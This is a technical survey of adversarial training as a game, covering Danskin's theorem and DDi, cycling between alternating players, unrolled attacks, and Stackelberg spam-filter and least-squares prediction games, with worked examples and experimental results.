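If the attacker has only one best response, this is the ordinary gradient rule. If several responses tie for best, a direction is sure to lower the worst-case loss only when it lowers the loss under all of them.

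In the talk *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher, a co-author of the paper, gives a small example. The loss is θδ, and the attacker picks δ between −1 and 1, so the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ gives a loss of 0 and is a best response. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient with respect to θ is 1, and a training step with learning rate η moves θ to −η. The attacker then switches to δ = −1, and the loss is now η. The worst-case loss therefore rises for any positive learning rate, though by less when the rate is smaller.

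In that example θ = 0 was already the best choice, so no step could have helped. A good step did exist for the two tied changes in the previous section, and Latorre and colleagues use the theorem to look for such steps. Their method, Danskin's descent direction (DDi), collects several worst-case changes and seeks the direction in which the loss's largest rate of change across them is as low as possible. To find it, DDi takes the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the gradients and moves the opposite way. For the tied gradients (1, 3) and (1, −3), equal weights give the shortest vector, (1, 0), so the method moves in the direction (−1, 0).

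Exact ties are probably rare in a large network, but a near-tie can also make a training step raise the worst-case loss. Suppose the loss under the second change is 0.01 lower than under the first. A step against the first gradient raises the loss under the second change by 8 times the learning rate, so the worst-case loss goes up once the learning rate exceeds 0.00125. An attack that misses the maximum altogether can even halt training, as in a case Liang and colleagues describe where the wrong input gives a gradient of zero.

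The corrected direction has not replaced the flawed one in practice. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* reports that DDi made robustness on CIFAR-10 rise faster early in training, but only for networks with smooth units and no batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales the network's internal signals. PGD training did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, and Latorre and colleagues say current theory can't explain why.

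Convex optimisation partly explains the success of PGD. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) uses a version of Danskin's theorem for losses that are convex in the parameters. For such losses, the gradient at any single worst-case input is a subgradient, the slope of a plane that touches the worst-case loss from below. A step against a subgradient may raise the loss, but a small enough step still brings the parameters closer to the minimum. Training with steadily shrinking steps can therefore succeed even though some steps raise the loss. Neural network losses are not convex in the parameters, so this only makes PGD's success less surprising.

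On text, much of DDi's apparent benefit came from making the model overconfident. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones and ran four standard attacks on them. An ordinary classifier kept 18% to 31% accuracy, depending on the attack, while a DDi-trained one kept 39% to 67%. But the DDi model was almost 100% confident in nearly every answer, so small changes to a text barely moved its output and the attacks had nothing to guide their search. When Raina and colleagues rescaled the model's confidence during the search and then tested the altered texts on the model without rescaling, its accuracy fell to 18% to 32%.

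They traced the overconfidence to a step in DDi that rescales each gradient to a standard length. Adding this step to ordinary, non-adversarial training produced a similar illusion of robustness. The experiment therefore counts against that step and the original robustness figures, but it doesn't refute the corrected reading of Danskin's theorem. Cevher also co-authored this paper.

### Players who take turns

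In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) studied adversarial training as a game in which the players take turns, each giving a full best response to the other's last move. The defender trains a linear classifier on features that are independent given the class. Each feature has an average of +μ in one class and −μ in the other. They call a feature non-robust if the attacker's limit ε is at least |μ|, so that the attacker can push the average to zero or past it.

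Suppose μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.5. A classifier trained on unaltered data puts a positive weight on the feature. The attacker responds by shifting the positive class down by 0.5, to an average of −0.3, and the negative class up by the same amount. This reverses the feature's correlation with the label, so the defender's best response is a negative weight. The attacker then reverses the shift, which puts the average of the positive class at 0.7, and the defender returns to a positive weight, so the cycle can repeat forever.

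Balcan and colleagues proved that the weight on a non-robust feature can never keep the same sign for two consecutive rounds. They also proved that the classifier fails to converge if there are enough weak non-robust features and the training objective penalises large weights strongly enough. Convergence would require those weights to shrink to zero, but the defender keeps returning to the features because they are highly informative together.

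The game nevertheless has a pure Nash equilibrium, and every equilibrium has the same classifier, which gives non-robust features no weight. In the example, the attacker can shift the averages by 0.2, so that both are zero and the feature is uninformative. The defender then ignores the feature, and the attacker gains nothing by shifting it further. Players who take turns don't reach this equilibrium because the attacker's best response to any non-zero weight is the full shift of 0.5.

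A defender who leads avoids the cycle. In the linear case, he can put the formula for the worst-case margin into his training loss, as in the previous section, and Balcan and colleagues show that this also removes the non-robust features. The alternating defender has the same model and data but treats the attacker's last move as fixed, which in effect makes him the follower.

Their result applies less directly to standard adversarial training, which makes one small update after each attack. With such small updates, a weight in the linear game that crosses zero overshoots by only about the size of one update, so it can hover near zero. Balcan and colleagues treat the standard method as an approximation of full best responses and report experiments in which it didn't converge. Cycling is a more obvious danger when a defender collects attacks on the old model and retrains completely on those.

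### Differentiating through the attack

Neural networks have no formula for the worst case, but the defender can still account for the attacker's reaction. *Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game* (Zuo, Liang and colleagues, 2021) does this by including the chain-rule term for that reaction, which ordinary adversarial training leaves out. Omitting the term is harmless once a zero-sum attacker has reached a unique maximum, but the attacker usually hasn't reached it after a few gradient steps.

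Zuo and colleagues treat the perturbation produced by a K-step attack as a function of the model's parameters, δᴷ(θ). Each step follows a known rule, so the program can differentiate through the steps to find how the final perturbation depends on θ. This technique is called unrolling.

As a one-parameter example, suppose the loss is θδ − δ²/2 with θ = 1. The attacker starts at δ = 0 and at each step moves by half the gradient with respect to δ, which is θ − δ. The attacker's best response is δ = 1.

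| Attack | δ reached | Ordinary gradient | Term added by unrolling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 steps | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.94 |
| Exact best response | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

After one step, δ is half of θ, so it would rise by 0.5 for each unit increase in θ. The loss is still rising with δ at a rate of 0.5, and the product of these two rates is the missing 0.25. This missing amount shrinks as the attack gets closer to the maximum.

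Differentiating a gradient step involves second derivatives of the loss, which take a lot of computation to calculate in full. Zuo and colleagues need only the product of these derivatives with a vector, which they can approximate with two gradient calculations and a quick extra operation. They consider the added computation insignificant, though it grows with the number of attack steps, which they kept small.

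They tested the method on translation and language understanding. Because words are discrete, the attacker altered the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, and the training objective penalised any resulting change in the output. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over three runs:

| Translation | Ordinary training | Best earlier adversarial method | Unrolled training |
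|---|---|---|---|
| English to Vietnamese | 30.3 | 31.6 | 32.8 |
| German to English | 34.7 | 35.5 | 36.8 |
| French to English | 38.2 | 38.9 | 39.7 |

With unrolled training, the language model BERT-base averaged 84.5 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, at least 0.7 points higher than with earlier methods. The larger BERT model scored 84.0 without unrolled training.

All of these scores are for unaltered text. Zuo and colleagues used a weak attacker because they wanted better ordinary accuracy, which strong perturbations can reduce. Their results show that anticipating the training attacker can improve a model, but aren't evidence of robustness.

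Unrolling could backfire for a defender who wants robustness. It calculates how the model's parameters affect the training attacker, and training can use that information to steer a weak attacker toward harmless changes. FGSM-trained networks can learn to do this even without unrolling, so unrolling is probably safe only with a training attacker that is already hard to mislead.

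## Spam filtering as a game with two different goals

A spammer gains nothing when a filter blocks a legitimate message, but a zero-sum game counts that error as the spammer's gain. A defender who trains a filter using this game therefore prepares partly for attacks that hardly anyone has a reason to make. In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) gave the two players separate goals. They call the resulting general-sum game a Stackelberg prediction game.

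The follower in this game represents everyone who sends mail, honest or not. Brückner and Scheffer call this combined player the data generator, and this report calls it the sender. Honest senders also want their mail delivered, but they usually don't have to change anything to get it through.

### What each player pays

The filter is a linear classifier with weights w. It gives a message with features x the score w·x and blocks the message if the score is above 0. The old mail consists of n messages xᵢ, with label yᵢ = +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The sender turns each xᵢ into an altered message x′ᵢ, and the players' costs are

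defender's cost = (1/n) · Σ L(w·x′ᵢ, yᵢ) + (λ/2) · ‖w‖²

sender's cost = (1/n) · Σ S(w·x′ᵢ, yᵢ) + (ρ/2n) · Σ ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖²

The defender minimizes the sum of a loss L, which measures how badly the classifier does on the altered mail, and a penalty proportional to ‖w‖², the sum of the squared weights. λ sets the size of the penalty. Penalizing large weights is a standard way to keep a classifier from fitting accidental patterns in its training set.

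The sender has his own loss S, which in the spam versions of the game rises with a message's score. He also incurs a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the altered message and the original, which represents the work of rewriting and the damage to the sales pitch. The number ρ sets the weight of this penalty, so the higher ρ is, the closer he keeps his messages to the originals.

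The full model also lets each player weight messages individually, so a provider could make a blocked business letter count for more than a delivered advertisement. Brückner and Scheffer had no data on these weights and set them all equal in their experiments, as in the formulas above.

The game has two stages. The defender commits to w, and then the sender, who can see w, chooses the altered messages. By backward induction, the defender's problem is

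minimise over w: the defender's cost at w and x′₁, …, x′ₙ

subject to: x′₁, …, x′ₙ minimise the sender's cost, given w

The altered old messages stand in for future mail, which does not exist when the defender trains the filter. The defender has to know S and ρ to solve this bilevel problem. Brückner's doctoral thesis, *Prediction Games* (2012), explicitly assumes that the defender knows both, and that the sender sees the whole filter and minimises his own cost.

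### Which way a message moves

The sender's cost has a separate part for each message, so he can deal with them one at a time. For a message x he minimises

S(w·x′) + (ρ/2) · ‖x′ − x‖²

A change at right angles to w would cost him something and leave the score where it was. His best change therefore lies entirely along w. Calculus gives its length, because the gradient of his cost must be zero at the minimum:

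S′(w·x′) · w + ρ(x′ − x) = 0, so x′ = x − (S′(w·x′)/ρ) · w

Here S′ is the rate at which the sender's loss rises with the score. He reduces the features that count against his message and increases those that count in its favour, each in proportion to its weight. The new score is

w·x′ = w·x − S′(w·x′) · ‖w‖²/ρ

The simplest choice for S is the score itself, which Brückner and Scheffer call the linear loss. S′ is then 1, so every message's score falls by ‖w‖²/ρ.

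If w = (2, 1), then ‖w‖² = 4 + 1 = 5. At ρ = 10, the sender subtracts (0.2, 0.1) from the features of each message, which lowers its score by 2 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5. A spam message that scored 0.4 now scores −0.1 and gets through. At ρ = 50, the score falls by only 0.1, so the same message scores 0.3 and the filter still blocks it.

The sender stops at 0.5 because any further change would add more to his penalty than to his gain. At ρ = 10, lowering the score by s gains him s but carries a penalty of s². His net gain is 0.25 if the score falls by 0.5 and zero if it falls by 1.

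The defender can't keep the message out by making all his weights larger. Doubling them to (4, 2) doubles the message's score to 0.8, but ‖w‖² rises to 20 and the fall at ρ = 10 becomes 2, so the message ends at −1.2. This happens because scores grow in proportion to the weights and the fall grows with their square. A defender who treated the fall as a fixed 0.5 would overlook this. Danskin's theorem doesn't justify that shortcut here, because the players have different goals.

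The formula for x′ lets the defender include the sender's reaction directly. Brückner and Scheffer proved that one equation per message can replace the sender's optimisation problem if S is smooth and convex and the sender can reach every point in the feature space. The sender then has exactly one best response in that space, so the defender doesn't have to consider which of several he would pick. The resulting problem is still not convex, so standard solvers may find only a local optimum. *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026) is one recent attempt to solve such games faster.

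Real email doesn't meet the second condition, because a message either contains a word or doesn't, with nothing in between. Brückner's thesis therefore describes the simplified problem as a relaxed version of the original.

### A wider margin for spam

The linear version is a variant of the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier trained to put every training message on the correct side of the boundary by a margin. Spam should score at least 1 and legitimate mail at most −1. The SVM penalizes any shortfall with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·score), where y is 1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail.

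Suppose that the defender uses the hinge loss and expects every score to fall by κ = ‖w‖²/ρ. He then wants the altered messages to meet the SVM's targets:

- for spam, w·x − κ ≥ 1, so the original message must score at least 1 + κ;
- for legitimate mail, w·x − κ ≤ −1, so the original message may score up to −(1 − κ).

With κ = 0.5, spam must score at least 1.5 and legitimate mail at most −0.5. With κ = 0.1, the targets are 1.1 and −0.9. As changes are penalised more heavily, κ shrinks to zero and the classifier becomes an ordinary SVM. Brückner and Scheffer point out that the classifier resulting from the game was already known as the SVM with uneven margins. In the game, the margins are uneven because spam will move towards the boundary and legitimate mail will move away from it.

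The equivalence also shows that this attack is mild. Because it lowers every score by the same amount, a defender who could move the threshold separately could cancel the attack completely by lowering the threshold by κ. The filter in the 2011 model has a fixed threshold of 0, so training has to achieve the same effect through the weights, but in both cases the defence consists largely of blocking messages more readily.

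### Linear, logistic and worst-case senders

A sender with a linear loss wastes effort lowering the score of a message that is already sure to be delivered. Brückner and Scheffer's logistic version corrects this with the loss S = log(1 + eᶻ), where z is the score. Its slope S′ is close to 1 for high scores and close to 0 for very low ones, so the sender works on messages that the filter would block and barely changes those sure to be delivered. The equation for the new score no longer has a simple solution, but a computer can solve it quickly.

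In the worst-case version, the sender's loss is the negative of the defender's, S = −L, so the sender also wants legitimate mail blocked. Brückner notes that the game is zero-sum only when both penalties, λ and ρ, are zero. With a penalty on changes, the players still have opposite aims. He rewrites this penalty as a limit on how much each message may change, which leads back to the min-max form of robust training. The negative loss isn't convex, so the theorem about the sender's response doesn't apply.

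The table gives the scores after each sender's best response, for w = (2, 1) and ρ = 10. The scores in the worst-case column hold if the defender uses the hinge loss.

| Original message | Linear | Logistic | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam, score 3 | 2.5 | 2.54 | 3 |
| Spam, score 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.13 | −0.1 |
| Legitimate, score −0.4 | −0.9 | −0.58 | 0.1 |
| Legitimate, score −3 | −3.5 | −3.02 | −3 |

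The odd entry is the legitimate message at −0.4. The worst-case sender accepts a penalty to move it up to 0.1, where the filter blocks it. This amounts to an honest correspondent rewriting an email to look like spam. To withstand this, the filter must give up some of its margin on real spam.

A spammer cares only whether a message is delivered, which none of the three losses quite captures. If a delivered message were worth 1 to him and a blocked one 0, he would lower the message at 0.4 to just below 0, at a cost of 0.16, and leave the one at 3 alone because disguising it would cost 9. A sender with the logistic loss lowers the first message only to 0.13, so he spends money on a message that stays blocked. But the theorem requires smoothness and convexity, and a yes-or-no payoff has neither.

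### The case against assuming the worst

Worst-case training is the safer choice if the defender knows nothing about the opponent, because it covers every goal the opponent could have. Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024) show in *Adversaries With Incentives* that training against a pure adversary is the same as training against the worst of all possible goals, when the opponent's gain depends only on the true class and the model's output. They object that most of these goals are implausible and that defending against all of them reduces accuracy.

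They measured how much adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images, using an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. After adversarial training, the network correctly classified 45.5% of images under a worst-case attack and 79.8% of unaltered images. The same kind of network reached 93.1% on unaltered images after ordinary training, so the defender loses 13.3 percentage points of accuracy if no attack comes.

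Many attackers would fall between these extremes. Someone who tampers with road signs may gain a lot from having a stop sign read as "yield" and little from other errors. Ehrenberg and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained network with opponents who gained from only one of the nine wrong classes for each true class. Its accuracy averaged 69.9% against these opponents and 58.5% against a sample of opponents with three useful targets per class. A defender who knows which targets matter can concentrate on those and keep more ordinary accuracy.

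The defender may be wrong about the spammer's goals. Ehrenberg and colleagues therefore let the defender specify a set of plausible goals and train against the worst of them. A small set preserves more accuracy but may leave out the real goal, while training against a set that contains every goal is the same as adversarial training. They conclude from their experiments that a wrong set does cause damage, but that the damage is often manageable.

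A spam filter has only two classes, so the defender mainly needs to know which of the two errors the attacker wants. Almost all attackers want spam delivered. A filter trained on the linear or logistic version has no protection against the exceptions, such as a business that wants a rival's newsletter sent to the spam folder.

A defender could get part of this benefit without a general-sum game, by keeping the worst-case attacker and specifying in the threat model that only spam may change. In the table, the linear and worst-case senders do the same thing to the spam message at 0.4, and much of the difference between the two models comes from what they do to legitimate mail. Still, the general-sum model doesn't require the defender to decide in advance whose mail will change. Some honest senders, such as newsletter publishers, do adjust their wording to avoid filters, and the logistic version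 allows for that.

### Tests on four email collections

Brückner and Scheffer compared the three versions with other methods on four collections of email, each sorted by date:

| Collection | Emails | Period |
|---|---|---|
| An email service provider's mail | 169,612 | June 2007 to April 2010 |
| Public mailing lists, with spam from a spam trap | 128,117 | April 1999 to May 2006 |
| The researchers' own mail and newsletters | 108,178 | August 2005 to March 2010 |
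| TREC 2007, a public test collection | 75,496 | April to July 2007 |

They set aside the 4,000 oldest messages in each collection for training. They drew 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from these, trained every method on them, and repeated the procedure 20 times with new draws. They divided the later mail into 20 consecutive blocks and tested the filters on each block in order.

Their measure was the F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of blocked messages that really are spam, and recall is the share of spam that the filter blocks. For every block, they tested whether the difference between two methods was statistically significant at the 5% level and counted a win for the better one. Twenty blocks in four collections make 80 comparisons for each pair of methods. The logistic version's record was:

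| Opponent | Wins | Losses | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 69 | 6 | 5 |
| Ordinary logistic regression | 57 | 5 | 18 |
| Worst-case version | 48 | 9 | 23 |
| Earlier worst-case SVM | 30 | 18 | 32 |
| Linear version | 23 | 10 | 47 |
| Nash model | 16 | 14 | 50 |

Logistic regression is another linear classifier, trained with a smooth loss. In the Nash model, the players have the same kinds of cost function but choose at the same time.

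The 69 wins against the SVM are far more than chance would produce, but they are not independent. The same 20 filters were tested on every block of a collection, so one that did well in one month would probably do well in the next. The evidence is closer to four results, one per collection, and on TREC 2007 most methods performed about equally. Brückner and Scheffer attribute this to the collection covering only three months, which gave the mail little time to change.

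Brückner's thesis reports the experiment again on the same collections, but the ordinary methods rank differently. Logistic regression had beaten the SVM by 44 wins to 6 in 2011, whereas in the thesis the SVM won by 40 to 2. This reversal suggests that the baselines' results depended heavily on details of how he ran them. The logistic game version kept its lead, with 63 wins and 5 losses against the SVM and 68 wins and 5 losses against logistic regression.

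The 48 to 9 win over the worst-case version supports the general-sum model more directly, because both come from the same framework and differ in the sender's goal. The earlier worst-case SVM, which lets the sender rescale features, did better than that version, so worst-case models are not all equally bad. In the thesis, Brückner replaced that SVM with one that lets the sender delete words, and the logistic version then won by 56 to 1.

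Brückner and Scheffer also checked how the logistic sender changes legitimate mail. At ρ = 4, it added an average of 14.6 words to each spam message and deleted 17.6, but added only 1.4 words to each legitimate message and deleted 1.6. At ρ = 64, it added 7.1 words to each spam message and deleted 8.7, while both averages for legitimate mail rounded to 0.0. The model penalized changes to spam and legitimate mail equally, so the difference arises because legitimate mail already has low scores. This confirms that the model behaves sensibly, although the sender is simulated.

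On the service provider's mail, the advantage over ordinary methods shrank as the training set grew from 50 to 3,200 messages, while the extra computing time increased. Brückner notes that real spam filters learn from millions of emails. At that scale some of his methods would be too slow, and the benefit might be small.

### What historical mail can show

The senders in these collections had not seen the filters in the experiment, and some of their messages were already years old. The messages would have been the same whichever filter Brückner and Scheffer had trained, so the test leaves out the follower's move, which is what makes the game a Stackelberg game.

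The mail includes messages from real spammers who were trying to get past the filters of their day. Filters trained on similar mail tend to treat similar words as signs of spam, so a spammer who avoided one filter in 2009 may have changed his messages in roughly the way another filter would predict. This is a reasonable explanation for the game models' success. But products, topics and mailing habits also changed over those years, and the experiment can't separate these changes from deliberate evasion.

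The logistic version's near tie with the Nash model, with 16 wins and 14 losses, fits this reading. The linear version lost to the Nash model by 17 to 33. If senders had been reacting to each filter, one might expect the model that anticipates the reaction to do better. Because the historical senders moved without seeing either filter, these results neither support the Stackelberg order of moves nor count against it.

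Part of the improvement may come from blocking more mail rather than from modelling the sender. The linear version, which amounts to an SVM that leans towards blocking, beat the ordinary SVM by 54 wins to 6. The F-measure can reward this tendency. TREC 2007 is about two-thirds spam, with 50,199 spam and 25,220 legitimate messages by the count in *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation* (2025). A program that blocked every message in it would have a precision of 0.67, a recall of 1 and an F-measure of 0.80, despite delivering no legitimate mail. Brückner and Scheffer didn't report separately how much legitimate mail their filters blocked, though they had named this as a provider's main concern.

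The penalty for changing a message, ρ, is also uncertain. They chose both λ and ρ by cross-validation, which means training on part of the old sample and testing on the rest. All of those messages predate the filter, so the chosen ρ is the value that worked best on old mail, not an estimate of how much rewriting burdens a spammer. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) studied this problem for the Nash model in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*. They trained on the 2,000 oldest messages and tried to tune ρ on the next 2,000, in case spammers had already begun to adapt. The value of ρ made almost no difference on those next 2,000 messages, although it mattered on later mail. They concluded that ρ is hard to estimate without labelled future mail or some other knowledge of the sender.

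In the same paper, Brückner and colleagues also tested filters on altered mail. They calculated the changes the sender would make at equilibrium, applied them to a separate sample of old messages, and compared Nash logistic regression with ordinary logistic regression. On the service provider's mail, the changes lowered the ordinary filter's F-measure from 0.957 to 0.912, while the Nash filter scored 0.924 on unaltered mail and 0.925 on altered mail. In all four collections, the Nash filter scored higher than the ordinary one on altered mail, by 0.006 to 0.018, and lower on unaltered mail, by 0.001 to 0.033.

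This is evidence that anticipating a sender helps when he behaves as predicted. But the simulated sender had the same costs that the Nash filter assumed in training, which favours that filter. He also made the same changes against both filters, so the ordinary filter never faced a best response to its own weights and might have done worse if it had.

Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024) later retested the benefit in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* and found that it depends on how old the filter is. They trained filters on the 2,000 earliest messages of a collection that runs from 1993 to 2007, then tested them year by year. Instead of the F-measure, they used a measure that also penalises a filter for blocking legitimate mail. They also changed the model of the sender, who now generates new messages made of whole words and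 may have several equally good responses.

Up to 2001, the new game-trained filter was no better than ordinary logistic regression and usually worse. It did better in later years, when the ordinary filter had deteriorated. From 2003 on, it also beat the 2011 model with at least one setting for the amount of mail the simulated sender contributes. On a second collection, of genuine and fake Amazon reviews, the 2011 model was better from 2004 to 2006, and the new model matched or beat it from 2007. These comparisons somewhat overstate the new model's performance, because the best of seven settings could differ from year to year and a defender would have to pick one in advance.

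A defender who cannot retrain his filter for several years thus has some reason to train it against a simulated sender, even if it performs slightly worse at first. These experiments did not test such a filter against spammers who had studied it, and researchers have continued to test on archives. *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm* used four archives, including the linguistics mailing-list collection that Dalvi and colleagues used in 2004.

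## Computing the best filter to commit to, and the case of fraud

A defender who will keep a filter for years wants the best one possible, but the solvers for the 2011 spam game guarantee only a filter that no small change would improve. Such a filter can be worse than the best one because of how the follower reacts to the defender's choice, even when every formula in the game is linear.

### Why bilevel problems are hard

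Suppose the leader picks a number x between 0 and 1, and the follower then picks the largest y that exceeds neither x nor 1 − x. The follower's best response is y = x up to the midpoint and y = 1 − x after it. If the leader's loss is y + 0.1x, it rises from 0 at x = 0 to 0.55 at the midpoint, then falls to 0.1 at x = 1. A program that starts at x = 0.8 and always moves x in whichever direction lowers the loss stops at x = 1, even though the loss is lower at x = 0.

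The reaction in effect limits a continuous number to two values. Fifty such numbers have 2⁵⁰ combinations of values, about 10¹⁵, and extra constraints can rule out most of them in ways that are hard to foresee. *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) cites a 1985 paper by Jeroslow for the general result that bilevel problems are NP-hard even when all objectives and constraints are linear. A fast method for every case of an NP-hard problem would also give fast solutions to a huge class of scheduling and logic problems for which nobody has found a fast method. But this concerns the worst cases, and some families of games are much easier.

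### A game with an exact solution

*Optimal Learning from Verified Training Data* (Bishop, Tran-Thanh and Gerding, 2020) studies one such family. The defender trains a linear model to predict a number y, such as a price or a quality rating. The follower is a data provider who wants the model to output z instead. He may be self-interested rather than malicious, like an insurance customer who distorts his answers on a form to get a lower premium. Both players' losses are measured by squared differences.

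For an input x, the provider chooses the altered input x′ that minimises

(w·x′ − z)² + γ‖x′ − x‖²

where γ is the price he pays per squared unit of change. As in the spam game, only changes along w affect the score. Moving the score from w·x to s takes a change of length |s − w·x|/‖w‖, so his total cost is

(s − z)² + γ(s − w·x)²/‖w‖²

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to s is zero:

(s − z) + γ(s − w·x)/‖w‖² = 0, so s = (γ w·x + ‖w‖² z)/(γ + ‖w‖²)

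The new score is a weighted average of the honest score and the score the attacker wants. With a single feature and w = 2, x = 3, z = 0 and γ = 4, the honest score is 6 and the altered score is (4 × 6 + 4 × 0)/(4 + 4) = 3. To get this score, the attacker lowers x to 1.5, for a total loss of 9 + 4 × 2.25 = 18. His loss would be 36 if he left x alone or pushed the score to 0.

If the true value is 6, the prediction is now 3 too low, but the defender does best to stay at w = 2 because no weight gives an altered score above 3. Raising the weight to 4 would raise the honest score to 12 but lower the altered score to 48/20 = 2.4, because a larger weight also makes each unit of change more useful to the provider. A weight of 1 gives 2.4 as well.

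With α = ‖w‖²/γ, the defender's problem over all the examples is

minimise over w: Σ ( (w·xᵢ + αzᵢ)/(1 + α) − yᵢ )²

The formula replaces the provider's optimisation problem. The remaining problem isn't convex, but it can be solved exactly because the non-convexity comes only from the single number α.

### From two hours to less than a second

Bishop and colleagues searched for the lowest possible loss by bisection. Each step checks whether any weights bring the loss below a value q, then lowers or raises q, halving the remaining range. The check is a semidefinite program, a convex problem in which a symmetric matrix that depends on the unknowns must have no negative eigenvalues. The S-lemma, a theorem about pairs of quadratic functions, guarantees that the check gives the right answer even though the original question isn't convex. A typical run solves about 30 of these programs, and each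 is slow when there are thousands of features.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, made q one of the unknowns, which let them replace the search with a single semidefinite program. They then changed coordinates to make the matrix almost diagonal. This splits the condition on the matrix into short inequalities, roughly one per feature, and turns the problem into a second-order cone program. The work in each step of the solver then grows in proportion to the number of features instead of its cube.

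The largest reported gain was on synthetic data with 1,000 examples and 2,000 features. Bisection took 7,496 seconds (about two hours), the single program took 178 seconds, and the cone program took 0.37 seconds. The claimed 20,000-fold speed-up over bisection leaves out the 0.41 seconds needed to change the coordinates. Including that time, the cone method still took less than a second and was about 9,700 times as fast as bisection.

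Another test used 1,599 red wines, each with 11 chemical measurements and a quality rating from 0 to 10. Simulated producers wanted every wine rated at least 6, or in a harsher version at least 8. The exact solvers had a lower average error than ridge regression, a standard linear method that ignores the provider. They also beat the approach from 2011, so finding the true optimum improved the predictions. In predicting the number of comments on 52,397 blog posts with 281 features, the cone method was about 1,000 times as fast as bisection.

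The change of coordinates became the bottleneck as the number of features grew. The 2022 paper by Wang and colleagues avoids it with new unknowns:

u = 2w/(√γ (1 + α)) and v = (α − 1)/(1 + α)

These always satisfy ‖u‖² + v² = 1, so every set of weights becomes a point on a sphere of radius 1. The altered score becomes (√γ/2) u·x + (1 + v)z/2, which is linear in u and v. The defender's problem is now ordinary least squares, except that the solution must lie on the sphere. In the one-feature example the altered score is 3u, and u cannot exceed 1, so no weight could raise the score above 3.

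Their fastest solver for this version uses the data only in matrix-vector products, so it can skip every zero. This suits text, because a message contains few of the words in a large vocabulary. With 15,000 examples and 30,000 features, the speedup over the cone method depended heavily on how sparse the data were. When one entry in 10,000 was non-zero, or about three per example, the cone method took 991 seconds and the new solver took 0.037, making it almost 27,000 times faster. Real email is closer to one non-zero entry in 100, or about 300 per example. At that density, the times were 1,539 and 2.4 seconds, a speedup of about 640 times.

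A preprint of April 2026, *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, solves the sphere version by splitting it. The program keeps two copies of the unknown point. It moves one to reduce the squared error and rescales the other to length 1, while a running correction draws the two together. The expensive part of the calculation happens only once, before the first round. The table shows times in seconds for 30,000 features, with one entry in 10,000 non-zero:

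| Examples | 2022 solver | 2026 solver |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 1.35 | 0.68 |
| 30,000 | 1.69 | 2.01 |
| 60,000 | 2.23 | 5.79 |
| 90,000 | 2.78 | 8.97 |

Even the win in the top row is doubtful. The older solver took 1.35 seconds in a setting where the 2022 paper reported 0.037 seconds, even though the newer computer ran the cone method almost three times as fast as the old one. Something in the way the new experiments ran the older solver probably slowed it down.

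The preprint's claim to global optimality also has a gap. It argues that the method ends at a point that meets the first-order conditions for a minimum, and that every such point is optimal. The second claim is false on a sphere. If the true value in the one-feature example were 2 instead of 6, w = 2 would meet those conditions because the altered score peaks there, at 3, which gives a squared error of 1. But w = 0.76 gives a score of 2 and no error. On the real data sets, the method still matched the cone program's loss to within one part in 10,000.

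Computing time is no longer the obstacle for this game, but the game describes few situations. The meta-review of *Optimal Learning from Verified Training Data* (2020) for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published it, called the setting "fairly narrow". A spam filter fits the setting if spam has the value 1, legitimate mail has −1 and the sender wants −1, but the squared loss then penalises a spam message as much for scoring 3 as for scoring −1. The defender must also know γ and every provider's z. The researchers set these by formula, so the experiments did not test how well a defender could guess them.

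### When the attacker has several best responses

In the least-squares game, the provider has exactly one best response to any weights. In other games, the follower may be indifferent between actions that matter a lot to the leader.

Suppose a thief with a stolen card would gain equally from buying gift cards or electronics. The bank loses $100 if he buys gift cards but only $50 if he buys electronics, because it recovers some of the goods. Rule A lets both purchases through. Rule B stops both and costs the bank $70 in lost business from honest customers. An optimistic leader assumes that the follower will break ties in the leader's favour, so an optimistic bank expects to lose $50 under rule A and chooses it. A pessimistic leader assumes the opposite, so a pessimistic bank expects to lose $100 under rule A and chooses rule B.

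If S(w) is the set of the follower's best responses to w, and F(w, θ) is the leader's loss when the follower does θ, the two problems are

optimistic: minimise over w the smallest F(w, θ) with θ in S(w)

pessimistic: minimise over w the largest F(w, θ) with θ in S(w)

The bank can also break the tie itself. If it delays gift-card purchases slightly, the thief prefers electronics, and the bank loses barely more than $50. This makes optimism more reasonable than it sounds, provided the bank knows the thief's payoffs precisely. If its estimates are slightly wrong, he may still prefer gift cards. The same option can leave a pessimistic leader with no best choice, because shortening the delay always reduces the bank's loss, but removing it entirely brings back the tie.

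Benfield and colleagues chose the pessimistic version for their 2024 model because a spammer has no reason to help the defender. Their simulated spammer decides how often each of 1,000 common words appears in his messages, and the program generates spam with those frequencies. They proved that he can have several best responses, but the proof uses two settings that generate the same message, so the tie makes no difference to the defender. Ties that matter more may arise when he generates many messages. The experiments did not include an optimistic version, so they don't show how much the pessimism contributed.

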